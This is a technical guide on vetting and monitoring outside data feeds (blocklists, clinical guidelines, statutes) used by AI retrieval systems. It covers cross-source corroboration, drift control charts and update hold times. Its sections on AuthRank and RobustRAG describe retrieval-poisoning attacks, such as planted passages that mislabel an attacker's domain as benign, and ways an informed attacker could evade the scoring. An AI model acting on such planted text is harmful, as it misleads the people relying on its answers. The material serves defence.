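Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 entries are false and that the second provider lists none of those 20. The rule catches all 20 but also drops 940 true entries. An entry missing from the second feed has a 2.1% chance of being false (20 in 960), compared with 2% for the 1,000 entries as a whole, so the operator learns almost nothing from its absence.

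An entry's absence from a second feed is stronger evidence that it is false when the two feeds normally share most of their entries. Suppose 20 of the first provider's 1,000 entries are false, and the second provider lists none of those 20. If the second provider usually lists 80% of the first provider's entries, only 200 of the 1,000 will be missing, and the false ones will make up 10% of those. An operator should therefore measure the normal overlap between its feeds before deciding what a missing entry means.

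A contradiction is stronger evidence because another provider has to make its own claim. Suppose a provider that investigates domains declares half of the false entries harmless, and mistakenly declares 1% of the true ones harmless too. It will contradict 10 false entries and about 10 true ones, so a contradicted entry is about as likely to be false as true.

Blocklists rarely contradict one another, since they list only what is bad. To find contradictions, an operator also needs a list of what is safe. Li and colleagues made one from the addresses of websites that stayed among the 25,000 most popular throughout the study. Of the 47 feeds, 21 listed at least one of these addresses, including some used by GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. Automatically blocking any of them would have disrupted work at many companies.

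A provider that finds no problem with an item has not necessarily confirmed that it is safe. Li and colleagues also looked up file hashes in VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through more than 70 virus scanners. In the largest hash feed, which came from Facebook's threat-sharing platform, about half of the hashes belonged to files that VirusTotal had seen but no scanner had flagged. The researchers suggest the feed may focus on threats aimed at Facebook, which general virus scanners may not look for.

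An update can also contradict other providers by deleting an entry. If a blocklist drops a domain that two independent lists still include, the owner may have cleaned up the site, or someone may have persuaded the provider to remove a criminal's server. The operator can keep blocking the domain until someone finds out which happened.

A security team can let an entry found in only one source raise an alert but not block traffic automatically, and compare it with the other feeds again each day. Confirmation from another feed may take a while. When one of Bouwman and colleagues' vendors listed an indicator that the other already had, it did so more than a month later on average. In *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024) followed six serious flaws across 16 providers. For a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit, the first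 addresses appeared 30 days after its disclosure. That first batch contained 44% of the 149 addresses that the providers eventually published, and five days later they had published 98%.

### Providers that share a source

Suppose three providers answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a domain is malicious, and each is wrong 2% of the time. The operator goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

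3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. Voting makes the answer roughly 17 times more reliable than any one provider. But if all three copy the same upstream source, they are right and wrong together, and the vote is wrong 2% of the time.

| How the three providers get their data | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| All three work independently | 0.12% |
| Half of each provider's errors come from a common source | About 1% |
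| Two copy the same source; the third is independent | 2% |
| All three copy the same source | 2% |

In the third row, which is the easiest to overlook, the two copies always outvote the independent provider, so the result is no better than trusting their source alone. An operator who knows about the copying can count the two as one provider and compare it with the independent one. Both are then wrong on only 0.04% of entries. They disagree on about 4%, which go to a person.

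An operator can start tracing a shared source with the provider's documentation and any fields it has kept that name an entry's creator. Some providers collect from so many places that this information is lost. Li and colleagues bought data from one company that combined more than a hundred sources.

Heavy overlap is another clue that providers are reusing data. Bouwman and colleagues deliberately chose some open feeds that others often reuse, and two of the four open feeds, AlienVault and CINSscore, shared about 80% of their entries. But two providers can also agree because they watch the same attackers.

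Timing also does not show whether one feed copied another. Li and colleagues found that a large feed of addresses used for password guessing contained 93% of the addresses in a smaller one. The large feed listed 88% of the shared addresses first, which would be unlikely if it had copied them from the small one. But the small feed might have copied the large one, or both might have detected the same attacks. The researchers concluded that their timing data could not rule out copying.

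Shared mistakes are better evidence that two providers share a source than shared correct entries are. Independent providers often list the same real attacker, but they seldom misspell its domain in the same way. If an operator cannot establish where two providers get their data, counting them as one source is safer.

### Ranking sources by the support they receive

Checking the origin of every document by hand is impractical for a system that reads thousands of security reports. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) automates part of the work by scoring each document on how much later documents build on it. The idea comes from PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

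Security reports often lack formal citations, so the researchers had a language model infer them. The model compares two documents on related subjects and rates, from 0 to 1, how far the newer one continues the older one. The ratings become weighted links from newer documents to older ones. Each document *i* then receives the score

α(*i*) = (1 − β)/*n* + β Σ*ⱼ* *sⱼᵢ* α(*j*)

Here *n* is the number of documents, β is 0.85, and the sum runs over every document *j* that links to *i*. The weight *sⱼᵢ* is the share of *j*'s outgoing link weight that goes to *i*. A document with no incoming links gets only the first term.

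In a set of four documents, reports B and C both continue an older report A, while D is a planted text that nothing else builds on. B, C and D each score 0.15/4, or 0.0375. A scores 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375), or about 0.101, nearly three times D's score.

Older documents have had more time to attract links, so the method deducts 1% of a document's original score for each month past a chosen period. A report 20 months past that period keeps 80% of its score. The method also adds a credit based on the average score of the authors' earlier documents, then rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1.

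When a user asks a question, the software uses similarity to find twice as many passages as it needs, then keeps the half with the highest scores. It also gives the model the scores and instructs it to take them into account.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on a version of MS-MARCO with one to five planted texts per question. The method improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. The dataset has no dates or authors, so the test used only the links and neither adjustment.

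They also built a small threat-intelligence collection of about 300 excerpts. For each of five questions about well-known attacker groups, they added ten planted passages:

| Question | Planted answer | Best score, genuine source | Best score, planted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Cozy Bear linked to? | China (correct: Russia) | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| What kind of group is Fancy Bear? | An independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
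| Whom does Lazarus Group attack? | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

In the fourth case, the search returned only planted texts, and the model declined to answer because none had a high score. The researchers describe the five cases as illustrative. The cases are also favourable, since many sources describe these groups.

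A sixth test was closer to the problem of a new threat. The researchers planted a blog post that described an attacker's new domain as a harmless update server, and no genuine document had any information about the domain. The model called the domain benign without the scores, but answered that it did not know when it had them.

The method would also demote a genuine first report. In the four-document example, a real warning that nobody has followed up yet would score 0.0375, the same as the planted text. Author credit helps only if the collection already contains well-regarded work by the same person. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure how many genuine new reports their method demotes. Multi-source retrieval in *Poisoned Playbooks* similarly failed when no other write-up covered the disputed point.

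The tests also assume that the attacker does not know about the scores. An attacker who does could publish several texts that build on one another, or sign a post with a respected researcher's name. The researchers also saw planted texts pick up links by including true statements. A low score is therefore a better reason to seek confirmation of a report than to delete it, and reports with high scores still need to be traced to their source.

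### Answering from each document separately

Another approach limits how much any one source can influence the answer, without ranking the sources. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers.

Suppose a search returns ten passages about the interval between two vaccine doses. Nine say eight weeks, and a planted one says four. The model answers ten times, reading one passage each time. The software extracts keywords from the answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them. If the threshold is three, the software keeps "eight weeks", which appears nine times, and drops "four weeks", which appears once. A second version combines the model's predictions for each next word instead of comparing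 finished answers.

Having the model answer from each passage separately should help against planted texts like CorruptRAG's, which make the model treat the other sources as out of date. A planted text can still corrupt the answer drawn from it, but the model never reads it alongside the other passages.

RobustRAG has a mathematical guarantee. *RAGSentinel* (2026) summarises it as ensuring accurate answers even if an attacker knows exactly how the defence works, provided the number of malicious documents stays within a limit. Most defences are supported only by test results, which may not hold against a new attack.

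The limit matters because, in the vaccine example, three planted passages would be enough to carry "four weeks" over the threshold. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, nearly all the retrieved passages were false, so there was no majority of accurate passages to protect. The limit also applies to the number of malicious documents, not the number of people behind them, so one false report copied to five websites counts as five. Since the software already groups the passages, an operator could put copies from the same upstream source into one group, which would then produce only one answer.

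RobustRAG can also discard correct information. If only one of ten passages mentions an exception to a rule, the method drops the exception. This makes it risky for statutes, where a single subsection may decide the case, and for the first report of a new flaw. It also requires the model to produce many answers instead of one.

The later *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to passages that rank higher in the search or have a better reliability score. It has proven guarantees under certain assumptions, and it handles long answers, which earlier methods of this kind struggled with. However, its advantage depends on the scores, and an attacker who can raise a page's search rank also gains influence.

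### When guideline bodies disagree

Voting makes sense only if one answer is right and the others are mistakes, which is often not the case with clinical guidelines. Denmark and Finland, for example, give opposite advice on the rotavirus vaccine, each with its own reasons, and US officials and medical societies published competing childhood schedules in 2026. Counting how many bodies favour each option would not tell a hospital which schedule to follow. Averaging can be worse, because it can produce advice that no body gave, such as starting a screening test at 47.5 when one body recommends 45 and another recommends 50.

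The operator therefore needs to make two comparisons. The first is between copies of one body's guideline, such as the publisher's file and the copy in a commercial drug database. These should match exactly, so the operator should treat any difference in a dose, age or interval as an error or a sign of an outdated copy until someone shows otherwise.

The second is between different bodies. The hospital's clinicians should decide in advance which authority the system follows for which patients and purposes, because otherwise they will have to decide during an update. The system can name that authority and the date of the guideline in its answer. If another major body disagrees on a point that affects treatment, the clinician should see both positions.

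Other bodies' advice can still help to catch mistakes. If the chosen authority departs from advice it used to share with four others, the change could reflect new evidence, a political decision or a typing error. A pharmacist should review a new maximum dose that is ten times everyone else's before the system uses it. The pharmacist should find out whether the authority meant to make the change and has explained it, rather than side with the majority.

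### Checking legal copies against the original

In law, a provision has one authoritative text, such as the one published in the EU's Official Journal, so agreement among providers does not settle its wording. If ten commercial databases have all copied the same faulty file, the authoritative text still prevails over them.

AuthRank's scoring would be equally unsuitable here. With its original settings, a document loses all its link-based authority 100 months after the decay begins, but a statute remains fully binding until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.

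When a copy differs from the authoritative text, the software should first check that both show the law as it stood on the same date, because many apparent conflicts will be between an amended version and an earlier one. The software can then ignore differences in spacing and numbering style and report only changes in wording. A person should read these changes instead of relying on a similarity score, since a missing "not" matters more than a rewritten paragraph of editorial notes.

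Copies are still useful for finding errors. Almost any other copy of the Constitution would have revealed the gap on the Library of Congress's site in August 2025. The copies would have been right and the site wrong, but the Constitution's own text settles that, however many copies agree. When the official site is down, a legal assistant can temporarily use text on which several independent copies agree, provided it marks the text as unconfirmed and someone checks it when the official source returns.

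Two authoritative texts can also conflict, for example when a state law permits something that a federal law forbids. Both copies may be accurate, so comparing their wording will not resolve the conflict. The system should retrieve both provisions, with their jurisdictions and dates, and let a lawyer decide which one governs.

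## Monitoring for drift after release

Some errors get through both the sandbox and a staged release, and the feed keeps changing afterwards. Drift is change over time in a feed's content or in the system's outputs, and it can be legitimate, accidental or malicious. Outputs can drift even when the feed stays the same, for example if the vendor replaces the model, someone changes the search settings, or users ask different questions. An operator who measures only the outputs might notice the drift but could not identify its cause.

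### Measuring the feed, the index and the outputs

In the feed, software can count the entries, additions and deletions in each update, and work out the share that comes from each category and source. In the index, it can run a fixed list of queries and record which passages the search returns. At the output, it can count alerts, blocked connections and refusals, and rerun the regression set. Each measurement picks up faults that the others miss:

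| Fault | Feed | Index | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider deletes every entry on a rare drug | Deletions jump | Changes only if a fixed query covers the drug | Normal until a patient needs the drug |
| The operator's parser starts dropping footnotes | Normal | Passages go missing | Some answers change |
| One false passage matches many unrelated questions | One more entry | The same passage keeps appearing | Some answers may change |
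| The vendor replaces the language model | Normal | Normal | Answers change |

In their 2026 paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues recommend an immediate alert when a large share of the retrieved text suddenly comes from new or unverified sources. They give 80% as an example, but it is not a tested threshold. They also suggest measuring how long an outdated passage stays in the index after someone corrects the entry.

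Answers can stay much the same even when the index changes a lot. When Ning expanded a collection of web pages, an average of only 1.19 of the eight documents retrieved for each question stayed the same, but most of the answers kept their meaning. Staff should therefore use changes in retrieval to decide which answers to read, not to measure harm.

For the outputs, *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which a new version of the system chooses a different type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If 15 of 500 test requests change from an answer to a refusal, the share is 3%. Someone then inspects those 15, since some of the refusals may be improvements. The measure does not detect changes within an answer, such as an interval of four weeks instead of eight, so the operator has to check correctness separately.

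### Control charts

A control chart plots a count over time, with limits that show how much it normally varies. The version for simple counts, such as alerts per month, is called a c-chart. If the average count is *c* and the events are independent, the standard deviation is about √*c*, and the limits are

*c* ± 3√*c*

An alert that fires 100 times a month on average has limits of 70 and 130, so a month with 60 alerts is a reason to investigate. A smaller shift may never cross the limits, which is why chart users add further tests. A hospital study described below used these four:

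1. One point lies more than three standard deviations from the average.
2. Two of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side.
3. Eight or more consecutive points lie on the same side of the average.
4. Six or more values rise or fall steadily.

If the alert count drops from 100 to about 90 a month, it will rarely fall below 70, but eight consecutive months below 100 will trigger the third test.

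Monthly counts work poorly for rare alerts. An alert that fires an average of four times a month has a lower limit of −2, so even a count of zero doesn't cross it. Only the third test would detect that the alert had stopped, after eight months without one. Counting by quarter works better because the average rises to 12 and the lower limit to about 1.6, so a single quarter with no alerts raises an alarm.

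Other charts react faster to small shifts. CUSUM adds up successive deviations from the average, and EWMA tracks a moving average that gives recent values more weight. *Monitoring emerging pathogens using negative nucleic acid test results from endemic pathogens* compared several methods on laboratory tests from pig herds before a virus outbreak in 2013. CUSUM and EWMA gave the earliest warnings but raised five and six false alarms, respectively. The best method overall first signalled four weeks before the outbreak and raised no false alarms. One outbreak does not show which method is best for a blocklist or a vaccination engine, so an operator should try several on its own past data.

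### Change-point detection

Change-point detection looks for the date on which a series shifted to a new level. Suppose an alert fired 100, 104, 97, 101, 62, 58 and 60 times in seven successive months. The software tries every possible split and measures how much better two averages fit the data than one. The best split comes after the fourth month, with averages of 100.5 before and 60 after. The software then tests whether random variation could have produced an equally good split. Staff can use the estimated date to look up which update arrived around that time.

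The method can flag too many dates to investigate. *Signal Detection Using Change Point Analysis to Identify Safety Signals* applied it to 20,678 Japanese reports of problems with aortic stent grafts, tubes that reinforce the body's main artery. The analysis detected a significant rise in leaks in April 2015, two years before the regulator issued an alert. But it also detected changes, with at least 90% confidence, at 76 of the 174 points it evaluated, the first of them nine years before the alert. An investigator working at the time would have had little reason to single out April 2015.

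### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the shares of different categories have moved from a baseline. If category *i* had share *pᵢ* in the baseline and has share *qᵢ* now, then

PSI = Σ*ᵢ* (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

Suppose a threat feed used to consist of 50% malware, 30% phishing and 20% spam, and now consists of 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Category | Before | Now | Contribution to PSI |
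|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Phishing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Spam | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

Analysts usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as a minor change and one above 0.25 as a major change. Here spam's share has grown by half, yet the PSI is still below 0.1. These thresholds are conventions, so an operator should compare them with the feed's normal month-to-month variation. Zhang and colleagues recommend KL divergence for comparing users' questions with a trusted baseline. The PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

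The PSI is almost useless for finding a single false entry. If the feed has 100,000 entries and an attacker relabels one malware entry as spam, the index rises to about 0.0000000007. The attacker would have to relabel about 12,700 entries in the same way to raise it to 0.1. If the attacker changes an entry's content but leaves its category alone, the index stays at zero. The PSI is better at detecting broad failures, such as the loss of a source or a parser that puts entries in the wrong category.

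### Control charts at a hospital in Oregon

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) tested control charts on five years of data from 226 clinical alert rules at Oregon Health & Science University. One researcher first looked at a graph of each rule's history and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. The team investigated these and confirmed four malfunctions, attributed eight changes to expected causes, and could not explain the other nine.

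| Alert | Cause of the malfunction | Effect on the count | Flagged by control charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the standard order form for enoxaparin, a blood thinner | A new drug list contained the drug's real record, but the alert looked for a dummy record | Fell from 60–100 a month to under 10 | Yes |
| Give flu vaccine before discharge | Staff did not switch the alert back on for two flu seasons | No seasonal rise | No |
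| Record the height of blood cancer patients | The hospital had discontinued the department the alert was set up for | Fell to zero | Yes |
| Prescribe an antiplatelet drug for heart disease | Someone edited the rule | At least doubled, from about 200 a month | Yes |

Neither analysts nor users had noticed any of the four before the study. Wright and colleagues also found that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect.

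The charts suited 154 of the 226 rules (68%). The others lacked a stable period from which to calculate limits. Nineteen of the 154 had looked abnormal to the researcher, and the charts flagged 18 of them (a sensitivity of 95%). The charts also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal, so 18 of the 62 flagged rules were abnormal by the researcher's assessment (a positive predictive value of 29%).

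The 95% is how often the charts agreed with one expert looking at the same counts, not the share of malfunctions they catch. A second expert agreed on all ten graphs in a small check, but neither expert could have spotted an alert that fired at its usual rate with the wrong dose in its text.

Reviewers should expect about seven in ten of these alarms to concern rules that look normal to an expert. Only three of the 62 flagged rules, or about 5%, were confirmed malfunctions. The true share may be higher, because nine abnormal rules remained unexplained and the team did not investigate the 44 that looked normal. An alarm therefore justifies reviewing a rule but not switching it off. The workload might still be acceptable, since 62 flagged rules in five years is about one a month, although a single rule can raise several alarms.

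The operator cannot rely on the absence of an alarm for the 72 rules that the charts did not suit. These rules need another check, such as a calendar reminder for seasonal alerts.

The study provides evidence about a detection method, but not about how often outside feeds fail. The researchers chose alerts that the hospital had written, and they found no malfunctions caused by third-party content. They also investigated years after the events, when the record system had overwritten earlier versions of the rules. They expected investigations to be easier if started soon after an alarm.

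### Later work on faulty alerts

*Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six statistical methods on four alerts with known faults. Five of the methods found the faults in the alerts for lead screening and pneumococcal vaccine. The sixth found the fault in the thyroid alert for patients on amiodarone. Running two different kinds of method may therefore catch more faults than refining one, though it also adds false alarms. The literature review in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes a later comparison on hospital software, in which a machine-learning method that updates its own limits outperformed traditional control charts.

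Even a better statistical method will not explain why a count changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. The number of times one alert, about isolating infectious patients, fired rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic or change to the software. Interviews with clinical staff pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around then. The alert also went to bedside nurses, who considered it outside their job. The team recommended sending it only to infection-control staff.

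Many hospitals depend on people to report faults. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a member of an Australian hospital's informatics team said "you don't have anything that can alert you" and described relying on clinicians' reports. These reports are valuable because a clinician may recognise a wrong recommendation that does not change any of the counts being monitored.

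### Telling a legitimate change from an attack

When a measurement shifts, staff can ask four questions:

| Question | Suggests a legitimate change | Suggests a fault or an attack | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which update caused it? | A logged update contains the entries concerned | The entries changed without a logged update | An intruder may have altered the file before the provider signed it |
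| Did anyone announce it? | A notice, new law or court order explains it | Nobody outside the feed mentions it | Urgent corrections may come before the notice |
| How fast was it? | It matches the date of the announcement | It began before the announcement or has no clear start | Both honest and malicious changes can be fast or slow |
| How concentrated is it? | It covers the subjects in the announcement | It favours one product or comes from one contributor | A real amendment may change only one section |

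Suppose a provider removes 400 domains from a blocklist overnight in a single signed update, saying that the owners have cleaned up their websites. If staff find that 380 of the removals followed requests from one new account, the operator should keep blocking those 380 domains until someone has checked them, even if the update otherwise looks legitimate.

To answer the first question, the operator needs the log to cover model upgrades, settings and local policies as well as feed updates. The Mayo Clinic's team could not have explained the rise in isolation alerts from a list of software changes alone. The operator also needs past versions of the index. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) notes that organisations without a complete version history cannot prove what information an AI system's decision was based on.

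The May 2025 joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners associates gradual change with drift and abrupt change with an attack, because attackers often want to affect a model quickly and significantly. The agencies use "data drift" to mean that a model's input has moved away from its training data, which is narrower than drift in a feed.

A switch from miles to kilometres and a company merger, both examples of drift in the guidance, could happen overnight without any attack. After a merger, employees' new patterns of data access can look like a security threat. The speed of drift can help staff decide how urgently to investigate, but the log and an independent announcement are better evidence of the cause.

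The agencies also recommend monitoring inputs and outputs together, and in high-stakes fields such as healthcare they want operators to detect drift before it affects patients. Counting reminders is not enough for this, because the counts change only after the system has begun handling patients differently. A hospital would also have to check the vaccination tables.

### Slow poisoning and contaminated baselines

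An attacker who makes small changes over a long period can shift what the monitoring software treats as normal. Suppose a threat feed starts at 50% malware, 30% phishing and 20% spam, and each month two percentage points move from malware to spam. After ten months, malware is at 30% and spam at 40%.

| Comparison | Highest PSI in ten months | Does it pass 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Each month with the month before | 0.003 | Never |
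| Each month with the original baseline | 0.24 | In the seventh month |

Software that compares each month only with the one before will never raise an alarm if an attacker alters the feed gradually enough, so the operator should also keep a fixed baseline. Legitimate changes will also build up against that baseline, so someone has to review them and replace the baseline from time to time. The joint guidance advises operators to update their models regularly with current data, but updating a monitoring baseline this way without review would make the attacker's changes part of it.

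A fixed baseline will not catch an attacker who alters a few entries a month without changing their categories. Staff can instead group all the past year's changes by contributor, product or subject, which may show that twelve small edits favour the same company even though each looked harmless alone.

Thresholds can also be wrong if the baseline already contains the fault. An alert that normally fires 100 times a month has a lower limit of 70, so a fall to 65 raises an alarm. If the count was already 65 in half the baseline months, the average is 82.5 and the lower limit is about 55, so 65 is within the limits. A long run below the average might still set off the third test. Kassakian and colleagues had this problem because they calculated each rule's limits from its whole history, not knowing in advance when any fault had begun. They suggested monitoring alerts as they run and comparing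 new counts with those from a validated period.

### Too many alarms

Even a correctly set chart produces false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, about 0.27% of normal points fall outside by chance. An operator who checks 200 charts every day would get nearly 200 false alarms a year from this test alone. Checking weekly totals would cut that to about 28, but could delay discovering a real fault by several days.

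Teams that monitor a feed can develop alert fatigue, just as doctors can. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of roughly 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all dismissals. Staff dismissed those 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

The operator can reduce the number of investigations by grouping alarms by the update that caused them. If a new drug list changes the counts of 40 alerts, staff can open one investigation instead of 40. The operator can also set tighter limits for alerts where a failure could injure someone and looser ones for reminders about paperwork. Loosening every limit until the alarms stop would be a mistake, because small shifts would go unnoticed in all alerts.

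### Model upgrades that look like feed drift

Many operators rent their language model from a vendor, who may change it without changing its name. If the feed updates on the same day, a shift in answers could come from either change. Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking the versions of outside models and tools, but a version number may not reflect every change.

To help locate the source of drift, operators can keep a frozen snapshot of the feed and regularly run the same questions against both the snapshot and the live feed. If only the live feed's answers change, the cause is probably in the feed or the index. If both sets of answers change, the model or its settings are the more likely cause, although the feed may have changed too. The snapshot must use the same prompt and search software as the live system.

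Besides repeating each question, Ning recommends balancing the order in which the test runs old and new snapshots. Otherwise the vendor might change its service between the old snapshot's questions and the new one's, and staff would blame the feed for the difference.

### Feeds that stop updating

When a feed stops updating, the system's answers become less accurate as the world changes, but most of these measurements look reassuring. Nothing is added or deleted, the PSI between updates is zero, and the system gives the same answers as yesterday.

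*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a system in which a failed update could go unnoticed. It answers questions from scientists who submit molecular structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The software compares SHA-256 hashes of the source documents and skips rebuilding the index if none has changed. An optional job copies new documents from shared folders every fifteen minutes. If that job failed without an error message, the local files would keep the same hashes, and the software would skip the rebuild as if there were no new documents.

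Software should record when it last reached the provider as well as when the content last changed. URLhaus rebuilds its resolver blocklist every five minutes, so an hour without a new version means about 12 missed updates. CDC's vaccination tables can stay the same for months, so only a failure to reach the provider would be suspicious.

A recent download can still contain old material. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical legal assistant in which a faulty pipeline refreshes the index with outdated case law. The refresh time would look current, so the operator also has to check the newest date in the content, such as the date of the latest court decision.

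A model's confidence is a poor warning sign of outdated knowledge. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence did not single out facts that had changed since a model's training. A detector trained to identify these facts did better, catching an average of 66% of the errors they caused when it could send a fifth of the questions to an outside source. The test covered only the knowledge in the weights of four small models, not old passages in an index.

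Sometimes only part of a feed stops. If a provider combines 100 sources of similar size and one stops, the number of new entries falls by about 1%, which is well within normal variation. If the operator counts entries separately for each source, the count for the stopped source would drop to zero, provided the parser has kept the field that names the source.

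## Deciding how long to hold updates, and undoing a bad one

Holding every update for checking leaves an AI system with old knowledge, just as a feed that stops updating does. While staff look for errors, the system may let employees open a new phishing site, or it may quote a deadline that no longer applies. How long to hold an update depends mainly on how quickly its entries lose their value and how much damage a bad one could do.

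### How quickly entries lose their value

Phishing domains are the extreme case. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites a 2020 study in which the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim, and a 2018 report that most newly observed domains become inactive after four hours. A 12-hour hold would cover more than half of an average campaign. The real loss is greater because a provider must detect the campaign before listing the domain.

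Blocklists are already slow to add malicious domains. According to *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), domains that criminals registered themselves reached a blocklist a median of 16.3 days after registration, and hacked domains after 86 days. A further twelve-hour delay should be compared with how long the site will go on catching victims, which may be only a few hours. Comparing it with the 16 days makes it look trivial, but some of those days may have passed before the site did any harm.

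Indicators linked to software flaws arrive over a longer period. For the six flaws that Kodituwakku and colleagues followed, the first indicators appeared 2 to 30 days after disclosure. The first batch made up between 38% and 79% of all the indicators eventually published, so holding it back delays much of the protection. The study didn't measure how long indicators stayed valid, but it cites a survey in which 46% of respondents were unhappy that expired indicators stayed in their feeds. Holding back deletions also prolongs wrongful blocks.

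Clinical updates vary too much in urgency for a single hold time. A new starting age for a screening test can usually wait a week while a doctor reads it, but a notice that a batch of medicine is contaminated cannot. Both may arrive in the same file from a drug database, so a hospital needs to set the hold time for each entry instead of each file.

Laws usually state when they take effect. If a statute passed in March applies from 1 July, a week's review in March does no harm. Some laws give much less notice. The European Union published amendments to its AI Act on Friday 24 July 2026, and they entered into force the following Monday. They postponed many obligations for high-risk AI systems that, according to DLA Piper, had been due to apply from 2 August. An AI legal assistant whose operator held updates for two weeks would have wrongly told companies on 2 August that those obligations had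 begun. The operator could have prepared for the change, because the EU's institutions had signed the text on 8 July.

### What a hold is worth

Suppose 1 update in 1,000 is bad, a bad one costs $5 million, and a 12-hour hold catches 80% of them. On average, the hold saves

0.001 × $5,000,000 × 0.8 = $4,000

per update. Spread over 12 hours, that is about $333 an hour, so the hold pays only if an hour's delay costs less than that. The figures are invented, and the answer changes considerably with the inputs:

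| Change to the example | Saving per update | Hold pays if an hour's delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $333 |
| 1 update in 10,000 is bad | $400 | $33 |
| A bad update costs $50 million | $40,000 | $3,333 |
| The hold catches only 40% | $2,000 | $167 |
| The hold lasts 24 hours and catches 90% | $4,500 | $188 |

In the last row, the second 12 hours add only $500, or about $42 an hour. Shorter holds may be better still. Suppose one hour of automatic tests catches half of all bad updates, which saves $2,500, and delay costs $200 an hour. A one-hour hold then gains a net $2,300, compared with $1,600 for a 12-hour hold. Because both show a gain, an operator who considered only the 12-hour hold would accept it and miss the better option.

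The calculation treats every hour of delay as equally harmful. Delay may do the most harm in the first hours for a phishing domain, while for a statute it does none until the law takes effect. It is more accurate to estimate the total harm from delay for each length of hold and compare that with the harm the hold is expected to prevent.

A hold reveals a fault only if staff test the update in the meantime or other customers load it first and complain. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update of July 2024 after 78 minutes, so a two-hour hold would have protected a customer from it, but only because other customers' computers had already crashed. If every customer had waited two hours, they would all have received the faulty update at the same time.

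### Guessing how often updates are bad

The share of bad updates is the hardest input to estimate. If an operator has loaded 1,000 updates and found none bad, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of updates). In the example, the hold could be worth between $0 and $12,000 per update.

It takes about 3,000 clean updates to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is bad. A blocklist rebuilt every five minutes produces that many in under 11 days, while a monthly guideline feed would need 250 years. Even for the blocklist, a clean record is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker chooses when to strike and the operator may have missed earlier bad updates. The Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but a count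 of victims does not give the share of updates that are bad.

The inputs also have to be realistic for the feed. If a blocklist is updated 288 times a day and 1 update in 1,000 is bad, at a loss of $5 million each, the average loss without checks would be $1.44 million a day, which few users could afford.

It is easier to work backwards from the cost of a hold to the share of bad updates that would justify it. If delay costs $100 an hour, a 12-hour hold costs $1,200 and, with the other inputs unchanged, is worthwhile when more than about 1 update in 3,300 is bad. Staff then only have to judge whether the true share is likely to be above or below that. The provider's record of past corrections helps them judge how common honest mistakes are. For attacks, the main clue is the inventory's record of who can contribute.

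### Which entries may act at once

A tiered rule sets a different hold for each kind of entry, according to what the system would do with it and how easily someone could undo the result. Every entry still goes through the automatic checks. These are possible rules for the three fields:

| | Malicious domains | Clinical rules | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May act at once | New domain: block it for 24 hours, then longer if another source confirms it | Contaminated batch: warn anyone prescribing it | Corrected spelling or numbering: replace the text |
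| May only inform | Domain of a widely used service: alert an analyst | New guideline: show it beside the current rule | Law not yet in force: quote it with its start date |
| Waits for a person | Deletion of a domain that other lists still include | Changed dose, interval or category | Changed deadline that an agent would act on |

Entries that add protection can generally be held for less time than entries that remove it. In medicine the distinction is less clear, because withdrawing a recommendation may protect one patient and leave another untreated, so a clinician should decide which types of change belong in each row.

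The software should choose the tier from the entry's type, its source and what has changed, never from its wording. Otherwise a forger could get a false entry through by marking it "urgent". The software also needs a limit on the total number of changes in an update. If a blocklist that normally gains 50 domains gains 5,000, a person should review the update, even though each domain on its own could have taken effect immediately.

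Entries waiting for human review need a time limit. When it expires, the software should alert someone more senior instead of accepting the entry automatically. While an entry waits, the system can mark the old rule as under review.

### Emergency updates

An urgent change, such as a sharp cut in a drug's maximum dose, sometimes cannot wait for the human review it would normally get. An emergency update can skip the hold, but it should still pass the signature, version and format checks and a short set of regression tests, which together take minutes.

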